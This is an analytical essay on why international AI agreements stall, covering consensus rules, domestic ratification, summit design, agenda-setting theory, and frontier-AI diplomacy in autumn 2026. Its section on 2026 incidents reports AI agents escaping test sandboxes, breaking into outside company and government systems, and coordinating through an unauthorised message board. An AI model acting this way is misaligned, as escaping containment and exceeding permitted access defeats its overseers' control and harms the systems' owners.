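When every government at a summit has to accept a text, the least willing one limits what it can require. If 19 of 20 states would let inspectors visit their developers and one refuses, the consensus text will contain no inspections, even though the 19 could have made a useful agreement among themselves.

China did not join the ministers' detailed text at Seoul. Both China and the United States endorsed the later New Delhi declaration, which was much less specific. The comparison is rough because the agenda had also changed by then, so the need for consensus can't explain all of the difference.

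Majority voting would not solve this problem, because a state that loses the vote can stay out. Letting willing states sign a stronger text among themselves works better, but only if they can achieve something without the others. Rules on training frontier models would have a major gap if either the United States or China were left out. A smaller group could still do a lot about accident reporting or protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks.

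Barrett recommends splitting climate policy into separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries, because a single package is only as enforceable as its weakest part. Governments could similarly agree on how to protect AI models from theft without waiting for a deal on training.

### Winning at home

A government that reaches an agreement abroad must still get it accepted at home. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments while also facing legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Putnam calls the set of agreements that could win enough domestic support a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

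Ratification in this sense involves everyone whose cooperation the deal needs. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, but people outside the legislature can sometimes block one too. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say in whether the country ratified the London Naval Treaty.

Security agencies could similarly block an AI agreement. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, points out that verification could require outsiders to see a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its training process or the computing power used. The United States and China increasingly treat such information as strategic. An agency that refuses to let inspectors into a data centre can defeat a treaty that the legislature has approved.

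Chatham House notes that private corporations, rather than states, increasingly control access to frontier models and the computing power behind them. A government would need the cooperation of its AI developers to write and apply detailed rules, and those developers can argue that strict rules would help foreign rivals.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because doing so serves its interests, from involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise sincerely but can't deliver. Fear of involuntary defection can stop a negotiation, since governments don't want to make concessions to a counterpart that may lose the vote at home. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and has still not ratified it, which gives other governments some reason for caution.

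Domestic opposition can also help a government in bargaining. American negotiators repeatedly told Panama that a new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, which made it harder for Panama to ask for more. Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate the opposition they face, so outsiders have reason to doubt some claims that industry or parliament limits what a negotiator can agree to.

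International pressure can also help one side of a domestic dispute. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to lift domestic oil price controls. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The summit gave each minority the argument it needed, and governments carried out nearly all of the pledges, although no treaty obliged them to.

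### The summit format

Format alone probably doesn't explain the AI summits' failures, because the Bonn summit was also a short meeting of leaders under a rotating host, and it changed policy in three large economies. But Bonn involved only seven countries, officials had prepared the exchange carefully, and each leader made specific concessions in return for others. The AI summits have several features that make such exchanges harder.

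The host changes from summit to summit, and each new host can choose the topics and let its predecessor's promises lapse. To keep the series on course, GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* recommends an agenda centred on advanced AI and closely tied to the work of the government testing institutes. This would limit a host's freedom, and that freedom may be the main reason some governments want to host.

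Summit delegates have no common instruction to produce binding rules, whereas the Council of Europe's drafters had a defined task and met for ten plenary sessions. Delegates can approve a text, but they have little opportunity to bargain, for example by trading access to advanced chips for acceptance of inspections. The next summit will last only two days, 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That is far too short for a negotiation unless officials have nearly finished it beforehand.

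The AI summit series has no permanent secretariat. In an update to their memo on the series, Velasco and colleagues report that it still relies on informal structures and an improvised secretariat after the New Delhi summit. No staff are assigned to record promises or prepare options for the next host. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will track past and future commitments itself. This is useful, but a private group can't require a government to answer its questions.

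Summits have fixed dates, and leaders need something to announce on the day. Investors can pledge a large sum in time, but an inspection system may need years of technical work and offers no photo opportunity. A deadline works better when participants have agreed in advance what they will deliver, as the companies had at Seoul.

Switzerland has begun preparing unusually early for the 2027 Geneva AI Summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government set the summit's strategic direction in August 2026, chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work, and budgeted nearly 6 million francs. Swiss officials are also considering how to give the summit series a lasting institutional form, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. A host can pay for its own summit, but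 a permanent secretariat would need later hosts to fund it and accept its advice.

### Uncertainty and speed

States find it easier to act together when they know where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which players pay from their own funds to keep the group below a dangerous threshold. Groups usually succeed when players know the threshold, but coordination collapses when they don't. Even then, groups do better than they would with no threshold.

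A known threshold lets each player see that its own contribution could be decisive. If the threshold is uncertain, a player can hope the group will be safe anyway, or fear that its money will be wasted. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that this uncertainty can turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody knows how capable an AI model would have to be to escape human control. The ministers who promised at Seoul to work on shared thresholds never set any. The effect found in laboratory games may not be the same size in diplomacy, because the players risk small sums and don't represent governments, but the mechanism seems plausible for AI.

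Roussel and colleagues found that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can count on winning. Clearer evidence of danger should therefore help an agreement, but clearer signs that victory is close could destroy one.

The pace of AI development makes these obstacles worse. The Council of Europe took 58 months to get from the first request for a study to an agreed text. If the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles every seven months, the slow end of the UN panel's estimate, it grows more than 250-fold in that time.

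Governments also change their minds about what AI is for. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which officials first treated as a technical law about consumer markets. As public interest in AI grew, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened bargains they had not made, and almost let the law fail. An international treaty would face the same risk in every participating country at once.

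### Is a global push premature?

Leicht concludes that advocates should mostly stop trying to negotiate global rules in advance. The United States can regulate its own developers without a treaty and wants little from others on AI, while countries that follow a Chinese initiative may lose access to American chips and models. Other governments have too little leverage and expertise to lead, and they disagree about how important AI is. Leicht notes that India and the EU put up surprisingly little resistance when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips.

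On this view, agreements will respond to specific events, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or an arms race that becomes too expensive. One of Leicht's historical models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Another is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country. The practical advice is to inform more governments now and to keep narrow, modular proposals ready for leaders who will have to decide quickly.

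The essay calls preventive governance nearly impossible, not inherently harmful, but a premature push for it could still do damage. Experts may spend years designing institutions that no major power will join. The leading powers may also see an initiative by smaller countries as an attempt to catch up, and work to defeat it.

One reply is that incentives can change. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, restraint can serve a competitor's own interest once the perceived danger is high enough. By September 2026 the heads of leading American developers were speaking in favour of slowing down, although Leicht had expected a wake-up call to become less likely as policymakers got used to AI progress.

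A second reply is that governments might be unable to recover from losing control of an AI system, whereas Britain and the United States could stop building battleships after years of waste. Chatham House agrees with Leicht that rapid progress may require a crisis, but adds that governments that wait for one without preparing may get badly designed rules.

The Iran deal supports doing more preparation than Leicht's argument suggests. It relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had founded in 1957. A quick AI deal would also need trained inspectors and tested methods, which nobody can create during crisis talks. Leicht makes a strong case against relying entirely on a comprehensive treaty now, but the case against building verification methods and small standing institutions in advance is much weaker, since a reactive agreement would need them too.

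### Telling the obstacles apart

Better design can remove procedural obstacles and reduce the assurance problem and some of the difficulties caused by rapid change. But it cannot make a government want an agreement it sees as a strategic loss, or by itself create a majority in a hostile parliament.

| Obstacle | Sign that it is at work | What better design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | A state wants others bound but stays out, even when it could check on them | Little, unless staying out becomes costly |
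| Lack of assurance | States offer restraint if others reciprocate, and accept inspections | A lot, through verification and a simultaneous start |
| Depth against participation | States leave the talks as the duties become stricter | Some, by starting with fewer members or narrower duties |
| Consensus | A group signs a stronger text once it may do so without the rest | A lot, through optional agreements |
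| Domestic opposition | Leaders reach a deal and a legislature or agency blocks it | Some, by consulting those groups early |
| Summit format | The same governments agree on more in another forum | A lot, through a mandate and permanent staff |
| Uncertainty about risk | Positions converge after governments see the same test results | Some, through shared measurements |
| Fast technical change | Governments reopen settled terms after a new model appears | Some, by leaving details to a body that can revise them |

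These signs can mislead because, as Putnam notes, a government may blame a deliberate refusal on domestic opposition. How a government responds to an offer is better evidence than what it says. If a state says that it can't restrain its developers because it can't check on its rivals, the others can offer it a workable inspection system. Acceptance would suggest that assurance was the main problem, while continued refusal would point to free-riding or the prize for winning.

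The Geneva summit could easily test whether the search for consensus keeps states from accepting specific duties. Alongside the common declaration, it could open an optional text containing one such duty, such as reporting serious AI accidents to other governments within a fixed time. If many states signed, that would show that the search for a universal text had kept them from committing earlier. If almost none did, a different drafting procedure would be unlikely to help.

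## How an issue gets onto leaders' agendas and how it drops off

A head of government can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time. Many obstacles to an agreement therefore remain because nobody with the power to remove them is thinking about them. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems get leaders' attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists obstacles to this process, including limited time, competing demands and outside shocks, and warns that an opportunity can pass before anyone has enough evidence for a workable solution.

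Most research on this subject covers American domestic policy or humanitarian campaigns. Applying it to a treaty on frontier AI takes some guesswork, so it helps to ask what evidence would show that each theory doesn't fit.

### Attention without a proposal

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US federal government, published the best-known theory in 1984. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon rejected the tidy picture in which officials identify a problem, work out the options and choose the best. Kingdon instead described three "streams" that run largely independently:

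- **Problems.** Attention jumps from one problem to another, often after a dramatic event.
- **Policies.** Specialists slowly develop solutions. An idea tends to survive if it is technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to experts, the public and elected politicians.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood give politicians a motive to act, or remove it.

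A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, an available solution and favorable politics coincide. Leaders' attention shifts much faster than policy can be drafted, so advocates have to prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. Attention may last only if policymakers know a solution exists, since a minister has little reason to focus on a danger that nobody can reduce.

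Policy windows close when a crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal wins enough support, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. They also close when the problem seems to have been fixed. Summit diplomacy risks this because a declaration can make leaders feel they have dealt with AI.

Kingdon's theory predicts that a surge of concern about AI will produce only a declaration unless a detailed draft agreement is ready. The Bletchley summit, where governments had no draft rules, fits this well. A binding agreement that officials drafted from scratch during a surge would count against the theory, as would several policy windows in which all three streams came together and no action followed.

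The theory is hard to refute in practice, because after any failure someone can say that one stream was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can turn such a flexible metaphor into something measurable. To test it fairly, researchers would need to record, before the outcome is known, whether a text, a sponsor and a willing government exist.

### Why attention fades and what remains

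The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem is serious and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the way things are.
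4. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem returns to public notice only occasionally, but organisations founded during the surge usually survive.

The AI summits followed a similar course. Alarm at Bletchley gave way to complaints about regulation in Paris, and by New Delhi interest in frontier risk was fading. The testing institutes and the scientific report survived, as Downs would expect.

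*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Reorganising an agency doesn't always change policy, but the result suggests that a surge of attention can have lasting effects if governments use it to create staffed bodies. The peaks in agency activity came during or just after the height of public concern, so governments have little time to create these bodies.

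AI may not go through the whole issue-attention cycle. Anthony Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting many others or a powerful few, and that are no longer exciting. If AI cost a large share of people their jobs, it would no longer hurt only a minority, and new models keep it exciting. The return of frontier AI to leaders' agendas in autumn 2026 could be one of the occasional revivals of interest that occur in the cycle's fifth stage. But the cycle would be a poor guide if attention stayed high for years without fresh shocks, even after everyone understood the costs of regulation.

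### Long stability and sudden change

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) tries to explain why the same institutions make tiny adjustments for years and then change course abruptly. Governments leave most subjects to separate communities of officials, experts and interest groups. A single interest that dominates one of these communities has a "policy monopoly", which depends on a simple and favourable public image.

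Nuclear power is the classic example. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were convinced it was dangerous (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*). When an issue's image changes, people who had left it to specialists get involved, and each newcomer makes it easier for others to join. Once the issue reaches the president and Congress, which can handle only a few issues at a time, policy can change a great deal.

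US crime policy shows how quickly an issue can gain and lose leaders' attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and specialists took over again. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same unevenness in 60 categories of federal spending between 1947 and 2003. Most annual changes were tiny, a surprising number were huge, and few were moderate.

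Technology ministries and AI developers come closest to having a policy monopoly on AI, which is seen as a matter of economic growth. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts several years of minor, mostly voluntary measures, followed by a large change once security, labour or health ministries begin to see AI as their problem too. Moderate tightening of the rules every year would be evidence against the theory.

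The theory does not predict which direction a sudden change will take. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of both enthusiasm and criticism, and the investment announcements in Paris were part of a wave of enthusiasm. They also found that decisions reflect public priorities less when institutions make those decisions hard to take. Treaties need agreement abroad and ratification at home, so the long quiet periods are probably even longer in international politics.

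### How a norm spreads between states

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as the expectation that armies don't attack medics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in how a norm takes hold. First, campaigners persuade some states to adopt it. After a tipping point, it spreads in a "cascade" as other governments adopt it to protect their reputation or to belong. Finally, people take it for granted.

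Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its tipping point, counting from the Seneca Falls women's rights convention in 1848. By 1930, 20 countries had adopted it, about a third of those that then existed. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, including countries where nobody was pressing for it at home. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. About 60 countries supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

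Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it, which today would mean about 65. Many more states than that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contains no specific duty for other states to copy. Clear and specific norms probably spread better. A requirement to let an outside body test a frontier model before release could become a norm, but "make AI trustworthy" is too vague.

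Which states join also matters. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which produced land mines, backed the ban in mid-1997, and the norm spread even though the United States stayed out. A norm of reporting serious AI incidents could likewise begin without the United States and China, but a limit on training frontier models could not.

Finnemore and Sikkink also cite evidence that campaigns do best when the victims are innocent, the harm is physical and its cause is easy to see. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital fits this description much better than a gradual loss of human control. The theory would look wrong for AI if a third of states, including the critical ones, backed a clear rule and support then stopped growing. But the one-third figure is only a pattern from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody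 has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

### How organisations choose their causes

Somebody has to campaign for a norm before states adopt it, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that a few central organisations decide which campaigns take off. Carpenter's *The Politics of Advocacy*, in World Politics Review, describes how campaigners warned about fully autonomous weapons from 2004 and the big humanitarian groups virtually ignored them. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. They launched it in April 2013, when the weapons did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them.

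The seriousness of a problem doesn't fully explain whether it gets onto an agenda. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) examined the stigma against children born of wartime rape, an issue human rights groups had largely passed over. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners in focus groups how leading organisations select issues. When judging specific issues, participants most consistently mentioned the nature of the issue and relations between organisations in the advocacy network.

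If this theory is right, a treaty on frontier AI will remain a specialist cause until a large humanitarian, medical or human rights organisation adopts it. Advocates should therefore find out which organisations other groups follow, and how AI fits into those organisations' existing work. Oxfam's *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas* likewise recommends looking at the wider network behind a campaign, not just its most visible members.

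The AI summits are evidence against a strict version of the theory, because the British government put frontier risk on the agenda without any such organisation leading the way. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter accepts that a trigger event can also put an issue on the agenda but gives no examples. Adoption by a major organisation doesn't guarantee a treaty. In 2025, 13 years after the Human Rights Watch report, governments were still discussing autonomous weapons at the UN.

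### Three shocks and the agreements that followed

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

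The final talks in Moscow took only about ten days, but the three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The Soviet Union rejected it but accepted a very similar bargain a year later. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections, and those tests continued for decades.

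A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked experts to draft two treaties, and its member states adopted both on 26 September. One requires a state to notify others quickly of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how states can request and provide help. The drafters could build on voluntary IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on the same two subjects. States did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

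The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but its members did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021. They missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted a text on 20 May 2025. The text still lacks an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines developed from them. States can't sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

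| Agreement | Time from shock to agreement | Forum before the shock | Text before the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 8 months | Disarmament talks in Geneva | Proposals |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Disarmament talks in Geneva | Draft treaty |
| Two nuclear accident conventions | 5 months | IAEA | Voluntary guidelines |
| Pandemic agreement | Over 5 years, still incomplete | WHO | No draft of a new treaty |

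A ready forum was not enough, since the WHO was there from the start. An existing text seems to have helped. WHO members agreed on amendments to their older International Health Regulations in June 2024, almost a year before they adopted the new agreement. But the test ban draft did not lead to a deal until the Soviet leadership wanted one.

The subject matter probably made at least as much difference. Three governments wrote the test ban, and reporting a nuclear accident is a small obligation. The pandemic talks involved nearly every country and concerned who would get scarce medicines and who would pay for them. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but both fast treaties postponed the hardest question. A treaty written soon after an AI disaster would likely begin with notification and emergency contacts, and leave limits on development for later.

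### Does AI governance need a crisis?

Chatham House argues that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction becomes unacceptable. A very visible failure, such as AI systems freezing financial markets or a model proving to be outside human control, could overcome the resistance of growth-minded governments and distrustful rivals. Leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and coordination would look like a solution. The article's precedents are Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments required banks to hold more capital.

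The most serious objection is that the first crisis may be irreversible. Governments could respond to Chernobyl because the damage, though terrible, was limited. An engineered pathogen, or an AI system that nobody could shut down, might destroy much of the society that new rules would be meant to protect. A smaller accident would do less harm but would also be easier to explain away, for instance by blaming the victim's poor computer security.

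Haste can also produce bad rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used anti-terrorism laws to prosecute dissidents. Rules rushed through after an AI incident could be equally vague, or cover only the kind of system that had just failed.

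Fear may also make rivals compete harder. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union signed the test ban but built up its long-range missiles until it roughly matched the United States. During the pandemic, governments restricted exports of masks and vaccines, and Washington and Beijing blamed each other for the outbreak. If the source of an AI-assisted attack were unclear, each side might suspect the other and speed up its military programmes.

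Chatham House accepts part of this criticism, noting that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Its article on the New Delhi summit advises advocates to prepare "crisis-ready strategies" because a crisis may come before they can build effective institutions. The remaining disagreement is about how much governments can achieve beforehand. The 1987 ozone treaty shows that they can sometimes act before the worst damage occurs. Preparing for a crisis is sensible, but a strategy that depends on one will work only if the crisis is small enough to survive and clear enough for rivals to agree on its cause.

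### What to prepare before a window opens

Almost everything that would help after a shock would also help after an election or a change of mood in a major capital. An organiser can begin with the following:

- **A short draft treaty and a longer one.** The short one might contain only incident reporting and emergency contacts. Lawyers from several governments should already have read both and marked the disputed passages.
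- **A forum that can meet within weeks.** Somebody needs the authority to call the meeting, and the participants need to know whether they may negotiate a binding text.
- **A sponsor in each important government.** Ideally this is a senior official who will stay after the next election, with contacts in the security agencies and the finance ministry.
- **A way to establish the facts.** Governments should agree in advance who will investigate a serious AI incident and what evidence a developer must keep.
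- **Protection against haste.** A draft can require a review after two years, and emergency powers in it can expire unless governments renew them.

Kingdon's conditions for a successful idea are a good check on such drafts. If officials in a few willing governments think a proposal is too expensive or technically impossible, it is much better to find out before a crisis than during one.

### How to tell that attention is fading

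Following several measures at once, as the crime study did, can help show whether a window is open. It is most likely to be open when news coverage, public concern and official activity rise together, and it may be closing when they diverge.

**News coverage** is the easiest measure to track. The share of all articles that cover the issue is a better guide than the number, because the total amount of news varies. **Searches** show what people look up on their own initiative, but Google Trends reports only their level relative to the peak in the chosen period. Searches for "AI" come largely from people who want to use a chatbot, so searches for a phrase such as "AI safety" or "AI treaty" are a better measure of concern.

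**Speeches** are closer to decisions. Nearly every government addresses the UN General Assembly each September, so anyone can count how many mention AI and how many ask for a particular agreement. Parliamentary debates and committee hearings provide more frequent data.

A count of all mentions of AI can be very misleading. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. In the same period, governments were letting their Seoul promise on shared risk thresholds lapse. Leaders were still interested in AI, but many had begun to talk about it as a source of investment. Mentions of growth, jobs, military use and severe risks are therefore best counted separately.

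A fall in news coverage matters less if ministries have already assigned staff and set dates for negotiations. It is more worrying when leaders still mention the danger in speeches but no longer name a next step, when junior officials replace ministers at meetings, or when a deadline passes and nobody sets another.

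## How frontier AI reached heads of government in autumn 2026

Frontier AI received less attention at the summits in Paris and New Delhi, but presidents and prime ministers took it up again in September 2026. Between 21 September and 23 November, leaders issued two joint declarations, the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety. Most of what leaders asked for and promised is public, so readers can trace how the surge of attention led to diplomatic texts and which ideas those texts kept.

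### The incidents and the warnings

AI agents had already broken into real computer systems that year. OpenAI confirmed that its agents took part in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public store of software packages. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes (closed test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports four other cases, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel later described how the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

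Leaders responded two months after the Hugging Face break-in, but within two weeks of a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill every human being and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also said development needed to slow.

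Not everyone in the industry or government agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every AI company has to make sure its own technology is safe, and President Trump called the threat to humanity "a HOAX", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported.

In Norway, the warnings reached Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, a report of 16 September 2026 by the Norwegian news agency NTB, quotes him arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response, and he expected to raise the matter at the UN General Assembly the following week.

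Støre's comparison suggests why the warnings had an effect that the incidents had not. A prime minister can treat a break-in at a software company as a technical matter and leave it to the digital ministry. But any politician can understand a chief executive who says, against the firm's commercial interest, that its own product may become uncontrollable. The timing also helped, because Støre was about to meet most of his counterparts in one city.

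This is one leader's account, and he was not the only one acting. A French diplomatic source had announced on 14 September that the Security Council would probably discuss AI the next week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). The warnings can also be read as advertising, in which companies exaggerate how powerful their products are. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, acknowledged this suspicion before the Security Council but said independent experts had confirmed what the agents did over the summer.

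### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published their joint statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is short, and each of its three demands is addressed to someone different:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who get enough access to assess the risks.
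- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

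The leaders addressed their first demand, for mandatory testing, to companies. But only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass such a law.

The third is the most ambitious idea in any of the autumn's texts. It links a stated level of AI ability to an action by governments, a link that ministers had discussed at Seoul and then dropped. However, the action is only a meeting. A summary for Norwegian readers in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) described a body that could summon the states that cross the limits. That would be a much stronger power than the text proposes, and the signatories asked UN members only to explore the weaker version.

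On the day of the launch, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the country's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call of this kind changes. He partly accepted the implied doubt, saying Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier and the consequences are global. The same is broadly true of most middle powers, states with real diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China.

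At launch the Call had 22 signatures, representing 20 states and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, probably by counting Finland twice. The initial signatories outside Europe included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Japan or India. Britain and France were also absent. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

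Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and used it to convene a high-level briefing on 23 September. This was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the meeting belonged in the Council because AI puts dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people, which makes it a matter of international security. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

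Four outsiders briefed the members, and they wanted more specific things than the 20 states had asked for two days before. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

| Speaker | What he asked governments to agree on |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
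| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and notification of incidents that affect global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, such as mandatory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions |

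All four wanted better incident reporting, including the heads of the company attacked in July and the company whose agents carried out the attack. An agreement covering only incident reporting looks achievable and would require little of states.

The briefers disagreed about the industry's responsibility. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Delangue warned against letting science-fiction imagery and frightening stories drive decisions. He thought the greater danger was an imbalance of power between the few companies and countries that have strong AI and everyone else.

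Governments disagreed more than the experts did. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that they could not prevent disaster by themselves, and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus.

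These positions matter more in the Security Council than elsewhere because the Council can impose legal duties on every state, as it did for terrorist financing in 2001, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States opposed new global structures and Russia insisted on national control, so a binding resolution had no realistic chance, and the meeting was a briefing that produced only speeches.

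Washington offered its own alternatives. Later in September, Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. His meeting with Xi that week led to a separate, narrow understanding with China on AI incidents.

### What a count of speeches can show

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. His figures appear in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, a UN News report of 20 November 2026 on Global Issues. The Center on International Cooperation cites a different UN count, in which 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier.

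Both counts show that AI is no longer a specialist subject in the General Assembly. About two-thirds of the delegations mentioned it, and a government that gives a subject a few lines in its main annual speech at least wants others to know it is paying attention.

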